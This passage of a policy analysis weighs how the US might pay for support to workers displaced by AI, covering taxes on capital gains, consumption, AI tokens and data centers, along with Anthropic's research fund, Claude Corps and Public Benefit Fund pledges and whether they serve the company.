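Revenue therefore falls relative to GDP only if the tax rate on the new income is below about 19%. Anthropic is probably right that this share would fall, but the margin is narrow. If a few companies earned enormous profits and could not hide them from tax authorities, revenue could grow faster than the economy.

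### What happens to the national debt

Dynan and colleagues also project the federal budget over 30 years. The CBO expects debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. They estimate how much lower it would be if AI raised productivity growth by more than the CBO assumes:

| Extra productivity growth a year | Who gets the extra income | Change in 2056 debt, in points of GDP | Debt in 2056 |
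|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | −39 | 136% |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth | −49 | 126% |
| 0.5 points, with 2% fewer people in work | The richest fifth | −49 | 126% |
| 1 point, with 6% fewer in work | The richest fifth, from capital only | −49 | 126% |
| 1 point, with 6% fewer in work | The richest fifth, from wages and capital | −94 | 81% |

The last two rows differ only in the kind of income the richest fifth receive. The lower tax on capital costs the government 45% of GDP over 30 years, which cancels out the whole benefit of the second half-point of productivity growth.

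All five rows still show less debt than the CBO expects, but none includes new help for displaced workers. The improvement may also be overstated. In the first row, 30 of the 39 points of improvement come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only two from higher revenue relative to GDP. Congress would have to let benefits and public services fall behind everyone else's income for decades, but in the past it has tended to keep much of this spending roughly stable as a share of GDP.

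Other countries may do worse than the US. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, simulates an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Tax revenue over ten years ranged from roughly flat to 15% lower, and the net effect reached −28% after including support for displaced workers. One reason is that profits may go to AI companies based abroad, where the country cannot tax them. The US has an advantage as long as its companies do not move their profits elsewhere.

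### The taxes on Anthropic's list

Anthropic names four possible sources of revenue for Tier 3, without advocating any of them or suggesting a rate.

| Source | Who would probably bear it | An easy way to avoid it | Effect on AI adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher capital gains tax | Investors and founders who sell at a profit | Keep the asset and borrow against it | Small, though new AI companies might find it harder to raise money |
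| Broad consumption tax | Everyone who spends, including from past savings | Disguise personal spending as a business cost | Almost none if businesses get a refund |
| Levy on AI tokens, computing power or revenue | AI companies, the businesses that use AI and their customers | Run a free model on one's own computers | Slows it, including uses that help workers |
| Tax on the digital sector, to pay for a "digital dividend" | Digital companies, advertisers and users | Reclassify digital sales as something else | Makes many digital services more expensive, including AI |

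Amodei was a little more specific in his own June essay, where he suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

### Capital gains that nobody taxes

A capital gain is the increase in an asset's value since its owner bought it. The US taxes the gain only when the owner sells the asset, and until then the gain is called "unrealized". Anthropic's investors, for example, owe no capital gains tax on the company's rise in value until they sell their shares. The top federal rate on capital gains is 23.8%, compared with 37% for income tax on wages.

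Waiting is valuable because the unpaid tax keeps earning a return. Suppose $100 grows by 7% a year for 30 years:

| When the government collects 23.8% of the gain | Left after tax |
|---|---|
| Every year | $475 |
| Once, at the sale | $604 |

Paying at the end reduces the effective tax rate from 23.8% to about 12%. An owner can also never sell, borrow against the shares to pay for living expenses, and leave the shares to heirs. The heirs are treated as if they had bought the shares at their value on the day the owner died, a rule called stepped-up basis, so nobody ever pays income tax on the earlier gain. This is why Dynan and colleagues assume an effective rate of 9%.

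Raising the rate without changing these rules would give owners more reason not to sell. Taxing gains every year would remove that incentive. By the method of Dynan and colleagues, and ignoring evasion, taxing gains yearly at 25.9% would raise the average rate on AI's capital income from 19% to about 26%, almost exactly the average rate for the richest fifth. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the increase would bring in roughly $700 billion a year. The real figure would be lower, because retirement accounts, charities and most foreign investors do not pay US capital gains tax.

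A yearly tax would be hard to run. Someone would have to value private companies, founders might need to sell shares to pay, and the Treasury would owe refunds or credits after a crash. The tax might also be unconstitutional, as might a federal wealth tax. The law professor Zachary Liscow, whom Dynan and colleagues quote, prefers to end stepped-up basis and raise existing rates on companies and high incomes. He argues that current taxes already reach about 60% of the economic income of even the richest 0.1%. His approach seems the better place to start, though it would raise money more slowly than a yearly tax.

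Any higher tax on capital also gives investors a reason to invest abroad. Dynan and colleagues warn that without international coordination, such a tax would raise less revenue and harm growth more.

### Why a consumption tax might come first

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) think a tax on spending should be the main replacement for taxes on wages. Korinek also helped build Anthropic's scenario model. Their paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describes two stages. In the first, machines do more and more of the work, but people still own the machines and spend the income from them. Even the best possible tax on wages then raises less and less relative to output, because there are fewer wages to tax.

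They prefer taxing spending to taxing ordinary returns on capital because it does not punish saving. Suppose someone has $100, the consumption tax is 25% and savings earn 5%:

Spend it now: $100 ÷ 1.25 = $80 of goods

Spend it in a year: $105 ÷ 1.25 = $84 of goods

Savings still earn a 5% return. A 20% tax on capital income would reduce that to 4%, so people would save less and the economy would build fewer of the machines that now produce most of its output.

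A constant 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on all wealth that exists when the tax starts (0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 20%). This implicit wealth tax makes the policy useful when income comes mainly from capital. The consumption tax would reach even a founder who lives on loans, because the founder would pay it when spending the borrowed money. It would also fall on retirees who had already paid income tax on the wages they saved.

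Poorer people spend a larger share of what they have, so a consumption tax needs a cash payment alongside it. With a 10% tax and a payment of $3,000 a year, someone who spends $30,000 a year breaks even and someone who spends $300,000 pays a net $27,000. If the tax covered all consumer spending, it would raise about $2 trillion a year at today's prices, and the payments would cost $810 billion. Exemptions for rent, food and health care could easily halve the revenue.

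The US has no national sales tax or value-added tax. In other countries, a value-added tax collects money at each stage of production and refunds businesses for the tax on what they buy. Korinek and Lockwood want governments to strengthen their consumption tax systems now. Anthropic leaves consumption taxes until Tier 3, when it would be late to start building a system to collect them.

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest what they earn, leaving little human spending to tax, so the government would have to tax their capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax is about 4% of the capital a year, equal to the rate at which people discount the future. Under other plausible assumptions, it is 11%. This stage is much further from the present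 than anything Anthropic describes in Tier 3.

### Levies on AI itself

Taxes on AI are more popular with politicians. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centers, chips, data, AI companies and employers that automate. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes several progressive plans from the months before the November midterm elections.

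The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Democratic representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced on 6 August, is the proposal closest to Anthropic's list. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that major AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%, and the money would create jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care.

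A levy of this size would pay for a modest jobs program at most. If AI companies had sales of $500 billion a year, a 3% levy would raise $15 billion. Raising the $320 billion for relief in the extreme scenario would require sales of almost $11 trillion, a third of today's GDP.

Linking the tax rate to unemployment has the same weaknesses here as in Anthropic's tiers. The tax would rise in an ordinary recession, but not if wages fell while unemployment stayed the same.

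Each way of measuring AI use has its own problem:

- **Tokens** are not a standard unit, since models divide text differently. Windfall Trust notes that coding agents use more tokens per request without necessarily getting more work done. A fixed charge per token would also become heavier as AI got cheaper. The House bill avoids this by taxing the tokens' value, but a company that runs a free model on its own machines does not sell any tokens.
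- **Computing power** is harder to hide, but companies can build data centers abroad. A general tax on it would also fall on weather forecasting and drug research.
- **Revenue** is easy to measure, but a tax on it ignores costs. If a company cannot raise its prices, a 3% tax takes 30% of its profit when its margin is 10%, and only 6% when its margin is 50%.

Some senators would tax data centers instead. Elizabeth Warren wants a tax based partly on the energy they use. Ron Wyden proposes an excise tax on new data centers. The Senate Finance Committee (2026) white paper on his plan would exempt internet infrastructure, small in-house IT departments and small local operators, which suggests how many distinctions such a tax requires. Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026) reported that draft legislation would follow in the fall.

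Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would stop AI data centers from deducting the full cost of equipment in the first year, and Wyden wants the same change. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, objects that this would complicate the tax code, draw arbitrary lines between companies and perhaps push investment overseas. For the tax news service Checkpoint, Leddy surveyed experts' views of these plans and found a common theme of neutrality, meaning that the tax code should not favor one kind of investment over another. That principle can count against special tax breaks for data centers as well as special limits on their deductions.

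### The case against taxing AI as an input

Most AI use is part of producing something else. Suppose a company can pay a person $100 to review a contract or pay $98 for AI to do it. A 3% levy raises the AI price to about $101, so the company chooses the person. The government collects nothing from the levy, and the company pays $2 more for the review than it would have without it.

Korinek and Lockwood therefore apply a result by economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, that governments should tax what consumers buy but not what businesses use to produce it. They would tax a household's chatbot subscription but not a law firm's. Since Anthropic sells mainly to businesses that connect their software to its models, a token tax designed this way would miss most of its sales, except where those customers' products were taxed.

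The example changes if existing taxes already favor the machine. Say that $25 of the $100 for the person is tax, but only $10 of the $98 for AI:

| | Price to the company | Tax | Cost without tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $100 | $25 | $75 |
| AI | $98 | $10 | $88 |

The company picks AI, even though the person is $13 cheaper before tax. Bill Gates describes this bias when he says, as Osmonbekov reports, that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Either an AI levy or lower taxes on labor would reduce it, but lower labor taxes would not discourage AI that makes workers more productive. Dynan and colleagues estimate that abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15%. But this would widen the revenue gap and weaken the idea that workers have earned their Social Security.

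Korinek and Lockwood also accept that a levy can steer companies toward technology that helps workers, at least until labor has lost most of its economic value. Anthropic nevertheless saves AI levies for Tier 3, where they would steer technology least. A temporary levy would fit better in Tier 2, alongside the measures to slow job losses, with broader taxes raising the revenue in Tier 3.

A tax on exceptional profits would do less harm than a levy on use, because a company that earns far more than it needs to stay in business will stay even if it keeps less. Anthropic's list does not include such a tax. Exceptional profits are hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky bet. If ten companies each invest $10 billion and only one succeeds, earning $100 billion, that looks like a windfall but only equals what all ten spent. Taxing it heavily would discourage companies from making similar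 investments in the future.

### A small dividend that can grow

The "digital dividend" on Anthropic's list comes from *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025), which proposes two safety nets because nobody knows how long the job losses will last. One would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The other, the dividend, would use a tax on the digital sector to pay everyone a small amount of cash, and could grow if jobs became scarce across the economy.

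A 3% tax on $4 trillion of digital sales would raise $120 billion, or about $37 a month for each adult. That is little help to someone without a job, but the government would already know whom to pay and how. It would then need only more money to increase the payments, though $1,000 a month would require 27 times as much revenue.

The tax is harder to scale up. Nearly every large business sells something digital, so officials would have to decide how much of a bank's or a carmaker's revenue to tax. The higher the rate, the more companies would gain by arguing that their revenue falls outside it. The tax could fund Marinescu's dividend at first, but a larger dividend would need a broader tax, such as one on consumption.

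### When the government can borrow instead

In a sudden slump, Anthropic supports borrowing rather than new taxes to fund payments to people out of work, which is standard economic policy. The payments keep people spending, and they end when people go back to work. If AI keeps unemployment high while the economy grows, the payments continue, and Anthropic wants permanent funding for them.

Borrowing $400 billion a year for two years adds $800 billion to the debt, or 2.5% of today's GDP. Doing so for 20 years, at 2% interest after inflation, adds about $9.7 trillion, or 30%. Faster growth would make that debt easier to carry, but it would also provide more income to tax.

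A government cannot know at the start which situation it is in. It could borrow at first and pass a tax that takes effect only if capital's share of national income rises above a set level. Dynan and colleagues suggest that kind of trigger for government purchases of shares. Such a trigger would respond to the shift that causes the revenue problem, unlike the unemployment trigger in the House bill.

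Anthropic warns that large deficits and inflation could limit borrowing, and conditions in late 2026 lend the warning some support. Prices rose 3.7% over the past year and hourly wages only 3%, Rainey reports, while unemployment is just 4.0%. Large deficit-funded payments now would probably push prices up further. Mass layoffs would reduce spending and might lower inflation, which would make borrowing safer. Deciding whether to borrow would be hard if jobs disappeared while something else, such as an oil shock, kept prices rising.

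Interest rates matter as much. Federal debt is about as large as a year's GDP, so each extra percentage point of interest eventually costs about $320 billion a year, the same as relief for everyone out of work would cost in the extreme scenario. An AI boom could itself raise interest rates, which the CBO expects to rise by roughly as much as productivity growth does. In the first scenario of Dynan and colleagues, debt after 30 years would be lower by another 12% of GDP if rates did not rise.

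If borrowing became too expensive, Anthropic would turn to regulation, compulsory private insurance and money from existing programs. Compulsory insurance keeps the cost out of the federal budget, but employers or workers pay the premiums, and a premium for each employee would make hiring people more expensive relative to using AI. Existing programs could not fund a basic income. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every person $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest.

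Inflation complicates the consumption tax too. A new 10% tax could raise the prices people pay by almost 10% in a single year, which would be very unpopular when wages are falling behind. Congress could phase the tax in by one or two percentage points a year, but would then have to start several years before it needed the money.

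## Testing the proposals and judging Anthropic's part

Congress would have to choose among these taxes and benefits years before it needed them, and nobody has tried most of them during mass unemployment. In June Anthropic pledged $350 million for work that might help, with $200 million for research on proposals like those in the framework and $150 million for a fellowship program called Claude Corps.

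### The research fund

Anthropic published the agenda for its Economic Futures Research Fund on 22 July. Its five priorities are AI in the workplace, moves between jobs, income support, workers' stakes in AI-driven growth, and public investment. To study AI in the workplace, researchers could randomly assign different AI systems to teams and compare those that workers helped design with those that managers imposed.

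Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund can support about 7 to 40 projects. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits with experience of large field experiments can apply, but individuals cannot apply on their own. The fund makes no direct grants below $1 million, partly because Anthropic found it hard to manage the many small grants in its earlier program.

As of late November, the fund's page, Anthropic's *Economic Futures*, listed the priorities but no grant recipients or pilots. In August, OpenAI had named the winners of its own competition for research on AI's economic and social effects (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*).

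The fund is large for social science but small compared with the programs it would study. The grants for state unemployment systems that the Labor Department canceled in 2025 were worth twice as much as the fund.

### What trials could settle

Using the costs from earlier sections, and leaving out the cost of the research itself, a $30 million grant would cover roughly these numbers of people:

| Trial | People covered | What it could show | What it would leave open |
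|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance for office workers under 50, at $10,000 each | 3,000 | Whether younger, better-paid people return to work sooner | Whether employers cut pay once most applicants have it |
| Training at the Per Scholas cost | 6,700 | Whether good programs can expand quickly | Whether they work when few fields are hiring |
| Capital accounts of $25,000 | 1,200 | Whether people use the money to change careers | Whether the accounts hold their value in a slump |
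| Guaranteed jobs for two years, at $60,000 a year | 250 | Whether office workers accept care or teaching jobs and stay in them | Whether millions of such jobs would be worth their cost |

Wage insurance looks like the best use of the money. The favorable American results come from people aged 50 or over who lost their jobs to trade, and may not apply to a 35-year-old paralegal. A research team could pay the wage supplement itself, without waiting for Congress. A trial with 3,000 people in each group would probably detect a rise in employment of about four percentage points, which is half the lowest American estimate.

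The choice of state would largely determine how much Anthropic could learn from its "fire drill", the rapid expansion of programs in one state. Ohio has roughly 250,000 unemployed people, so 6,700 training places would reach fewer than 3% of them, too few to learn much about whether trainees take jobs from others. Rhode Island has about 25,000, so the same number of places would reach more than a quarter. Researchers would also need to offer training to a larger share of people in some areas than in others, as the French experiment did, but in a state as small as Rhode Island, commuting between areas would blur the comparison.

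A drill would show how quickly providers can find teachers, screen applicants and sign up employers. It would be a much weaker test of how well training works in a deep slump. At today's 4% unemployment, training would look better than it would be in Tier 2, when trainees would more often take jobs that other people would otherwise have gotten. Running the drill in a county that has just lost a large employer would be more realistic.

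The results may also arrive late. Training often takes two or three years to show its full effect. A drill that began in mid-2027 would have two-year results in late 2029 at the earliest, only months before the range in Amodei's 2025 forecast ends in May 2030. Anthropic wants grant recipients to publish findings at key milestones, but these would help show how well the training is delivered more than whether it has lasting effects on pay.

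Trials are least useful for the decisions Anthropic has postponed. The agenda invites comparisons of taxes on profits, capital gains and computing power, but researchers can't randomly assign a federal tax. They can use models and past tax changes to estimate who would bear it, but those estimates will still be uncertain when Congress has to choose. Anthropic may wait indefinitely if it wants trial results before it backs a tax.

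### Claude Corps

Claude Corps will pay 1,000 people at the start of their careers to spend a year helping nonprofits use AI. Anthropic accepts in *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026) that AI developers have a responsibility to "invest directly in the workers absorbing the change". According to Anthropic's *Prospective Fellows*, fellows earn $85,000, about a third more than a typical full-time employee, and need no degree or coding experience.

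Anthropic runs the program with two nonprofits. CodePath, which teaches computing to students, employs and trains the fellows. Social Finance administers the money and leads the evaluation. Each host organization gets up to four fellows, a $10,000 grant, and as much as $2,500 in Claude licenses and credits for each fellow. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) describes one host, StriveTogether, which supports young people through a network in 27 states and wants its two fellows to help make its use of AI more consistent.

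About 100 fellows were due to begin online training on 19 October and to meet in San Francisco in the week of 2 November, before starting with their hosts. By early December they would have been with their hosts for about a month, which is too short to judge the results. Another 300 will start in March 2027, two months later than Anthropic first planned, and 600 in August.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Gamboa that the company would evaluate the program after its first year and then decide whether to continue and expand it. But the first fellows finish in October 2027, two months after the last 600 begin, so the evaluation can influence a possible expansion but not most of the original program.

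A fair test would need a comparison group, because people who get through several rounds of interviews would probably do well anyway. If more applicants qualify than there are places, the program could choose among them at random, then compare the later jobs and pay of those it accepted with those it didn't. The test should also track the hosts' staffing. One suggested project is a tool that screens callers to a legal aid clinic, work that a junior employee might otherwise do. The clinic might then help more people with the same staff, as Anthropic asks firms to do. But it might instead hire one fewer assistant, in which case the program would have helped one young person start a career while removing an opening for another.

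### What Anthropic's "fair share" might be

At the end of the framework, Anthropic writes that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", whichever tax or benefit the government chooses. It does not specify a rate, sum or number of shares. On the day it published the framework, Anthropic added that it was willing to help fund the measures it recommends, including some that private firms do not usually finance.

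Anthropic may not owe much tax soon under current law. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the documents for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, revealed "giant losses". American companies can generally use past losses to offset up to 80% of later taxable income. For the next few years, the promise therefore depends mostly on new taxes or voluntary giving by Anthropic.

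Anthropic took its largest voluntary step on 18 October, when *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5% of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic suggests the fund could make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. It gives AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem that may need "bolder approaches" than the research fund.

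These are Anthropic's main financial commitments since the start of 2026, along with its founders' pledge:

| Commitment | Size | Who controls the money | Link to displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research fund | $200 million | Anthropic | Research on how to help them |
| Claude Corps | $150 million | Anthropic, with two nonprofits | Jobs for 1,000 people starting their careers |
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, about $75 billion at the IPO price | A company that Anthropic owns | One possible use |
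| Founders' pledge | 80% of their shares, $112 billion at the IPO price | The seven founders | None required |
| Donations to Public First Action | $40 million | A political group | None required |

The share values are based on the company's $1.5 trillion valuation when it listed in November, reported by Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. At that price, the Public Benefit Fund would hold 375 times as much as the research fund. Yet even if Anthropic sold every share in the fund and gave all the money to people out of work, the money would cover only about 12 weeks of relief in the extreme scenario for 2030, when relief would cost $320 billion a year.

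The fund would grow with the company. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and Anthropic's value rose by half, the board could raise the stake to 7%, worth almost $160 billion. That is sensible, since Anthropic would be richest if AI spread quickly. But if a competitor's cheaper model displaced the workers, the fund could shrink when they needed it.

In June, Windfall Trust wrote that sharing equity with the public at an IPO would help show whether the framework was a "credible commitment or cheap talk". The October pledge partly passes that test. The sum is large, and if the fund gives the shares away, existing shareholders bear the cost. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, a limited liability company, so it controls the fund's assets until they are paid out, and displaced workers have no claim on them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported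 in late October that Anthropic had not decided who would benefit or how it would govern the fund.

Stockholder approval may be a smaller obstacle than it sounds. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written partly by a bot. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Outside investors would therefore find it hard to block the pledge or to make the founders keep it.

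Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' profits. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with large enough stakes can sue to enforce that duty. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points to the "wiggle room" in the company's IPO filing. Anthropic will also face heavy pressure to earn revenue. Zinner reports that it raised about $117 billion and has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of those commitments, $70.7 billion falls due within a year.

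Anthropic's political donations are a weaker sign of support for the framework. The company has given $40 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. The group focuses mainly on AI regulation, and support for workers is at most a side issue. Anthropic says the Public Benefit Fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political giving.

### Whether the framework serves Anthropic

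Windfall Trust also objects that the government ultimately has to pay for the damage AI causes. Economists similarly argue that a polluting company that keeps the profits and leaves others with the costs has too little reason to reduce the damage. The $350 million that Anthropic pledged in June would cover less than ten hours of relief in the extreme scenario.

Several of the framework's measures could also bring Anthropic business. Retention credits would go only to firms that adopt AI. AI-powered job-matching platforms would need a model to run on. Capital accounts could buy shares in AI companies. The taxes that would cost Anthropic most are in the last tier, and the company endorses none of the measures in that tier.

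Anthropic has a good answer to part of this. Developers usually keep only a small share of a new technology's value. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2% in the second half of the twentieth century. If AI follows that pattern, most of the gains will go to its users, and a fund paid for only by developers would miss them. Anthropic also argues that AI "should not be governed by the industry alone" and that only governments can support workers comprehensively. A company that volunteered to pay for everyone would also lose ground to rivals that paid nothing.

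Both points support a law that makes all AI companies pay, perhaps along with their customers, but neither explains why Anthropic has not backed one. Anthropic already wants the government to make AI labs report their effects on jobs, and in Tier 2 it would accept binding rules on how fast AI displaces workers, which could reduce its own sales. These positions are evidence against the view that the framework only protects the company, although rules that apply to everyone cost Anthropic less than acting alone.

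The plan's vagueness is harder to defend. Before the framework appeared, Hashim asked in *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* why Amodei's proposals were "so timid" if the danger was so great. The framework is much more detailed than Amodei's earlier proposals, but the question still applies to Tier 3. Nobody knows the best tax for an economy that has never existed, so caution about the government's policy is reasonable. But Anthropic could commit to a contribution of its own without knowing which tax would be best for the country. For example, it could promise displaced workers a percentage of its revenue or shares once unemployment passed 10%.

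The research money could create a subtler problem, because a funder can influence a field without changing any results, by choosing which questions get answered. To Anthropic's credit, the agenda covers taxes on AI. It does not list limits on layoffs or on the pace of automation among the topics for funding, though Anthropic accepts proposals on other subjects.

In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor (2026) asks how the offer might harm the "funding-starved social sciences". Someone who hopes for a second $10 million grant may hesitate to publish a harsh finding about the first. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, wants researchers to be more open about industry funding and to favor independent work. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting an outside panel choose the projects and guaranteeing researchers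 the right to publish whatever they find. Its own economists have published inconvenient results, including the scenario in which office workers' wages fall 42%, though they chose what to study.

Claude Corps benefits Anthropic's business more directly. Hosts must already subscribe to Claude's discounted plans for nonprofits, according to Anthropic's *Prospective Hosts*, and a year of projects built with Claude gives them a reason to keep paying. Hosts own whatever the fellows build, but moving it to another company's model could take work. Still, the direct benefit is small, and the gain in reputation is probably worth more. The free licenses and credits are worth at most $2.5 million, and Anthropic is spending $150,000 per fellow, far more than it is likely to earn from most of these customers.

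Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, doubts that any AI company will willingly set aside enough for everyone affected. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," she told Gamboa. She wants the public to decide what these companies owe and governments to do their own research on AI's effects. Her argument holds even if Anthropic's motives are entirely good, because a company can choose to stop making voluntary contributions, unlike taxes.

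### Whether the warnings are marketing

When a company warns that its product may replace half of all entry-level office workers, employers can also see how much they might save, and investors how large the market could be. Months before the framework, RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* (2026) questioned whether the company's principles matched its interests too neatly. Critics on the right go further. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suited it.

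But the warnings can also hurt Anthropic, because they add to the public's fear of AI, which encourages politicians to tax and restrict the technology. Daniela Amodei told Gamboa that Anthropic runs its research and business teams separately so that it can be open about AI's harms.

Amodei's motives are hard to test from outside, because almost any statement can be explained as marketing. When he sounded reassuring in May, he could have been calming customers, and when he returned to warnings in June, he could have been impressing investors. His forecasts are easier to judge. Unemployment has not surged so far, and if it is still near 4% in May 2030, his forecast of a surge will have failed, whether or not he believed it.

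### How others have responded

Brookings called Anthropic the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework. It described the wider debate as "a soup, not a plan", with proposals that address different problems on very different timescales. Anthropic's tiers bring some order to the debate, but Brookings' own report puts more emphasis on keeping people connected to good jobs over the next decade or two.

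Concern about AI and jobs extends well beyond the companies that sell AI. Windfall Trust reports that nearly 200 economists and technology leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a 2026 letter coordinated by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The letter warned about job displacement and described large possible gains in living standards, but it did not endorse Anthropic's plan. Even Daron Acemoglu, whose modest forecast Anthropic cites, signed it.

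Unions and free-market groups have focused more on particular policies than on the framework. The framework gives unions no role, which is a serious gap for a labor movement that wants to bargain over how employers use AI. The research agenda goes a little further by inviting experiments with workers' organizations.

The Tax Foundation opposes special limits on tax deductions for AI data centers. Chalfant reports that it won a grant from OpenAI, as did the American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute. The grant probably doesn't explain the Tax Foundation's view, since it has long favored generous deductions for investment of every kind.

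The White House does not appear to have responded to the framework directly, though Trump was promoting his own idea of public stakes in AI companies at the time. Anthropic's relations with the administration were already poor because the company had refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models.

### What has reached Congress

Some of the framework's ideas have close equivalents in laws or bills, but nearly all of these came first:

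| Anthropic's measure | Closest law or bill | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital accounts | Trump Accounts | July 2025 | Law, for children only |
| Longer, automatic unemployment insurance | Wyden–Beyer bill | July 2025 | Not law |
| Reporting on AI and jobs | Warner–Hawley bill | November 2025 | Not law |
| Rules on the pace of displacement | State limits on replacing certain workers | From 2024 | Law in a few states, for specific jobs or decisions |
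| Public funds that own AI shares | Sanders's plan | June 2026 | Not law |
| Levy on AI use | AI Tax and Work Protection Act | August 2026 | Not law |

Senator Bernie Sanders announced his plan on 1 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). That was nine days before Anthropic released its framework. Only the last bill in the table came after the framework, and its sponsors were responding to a much wider debate. There is little sign so far that Anthropic has changed what Congress is considering. The company does not appear to have endorsed any of these federal bills, although the Warner–Hawley bill would require some of the reporting Anthropic asks for.

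The House levy gives Anthropic its clearest opportunity to say what it considers fair. The bill's rates would already be rising at 5% unemployment, far below the level at which Anthropic would consider such a tax. The starting rate of 3% would raise $3 billion a year on every $100 billion of AI revenue, almost nine times what Anthropic pledged in June.
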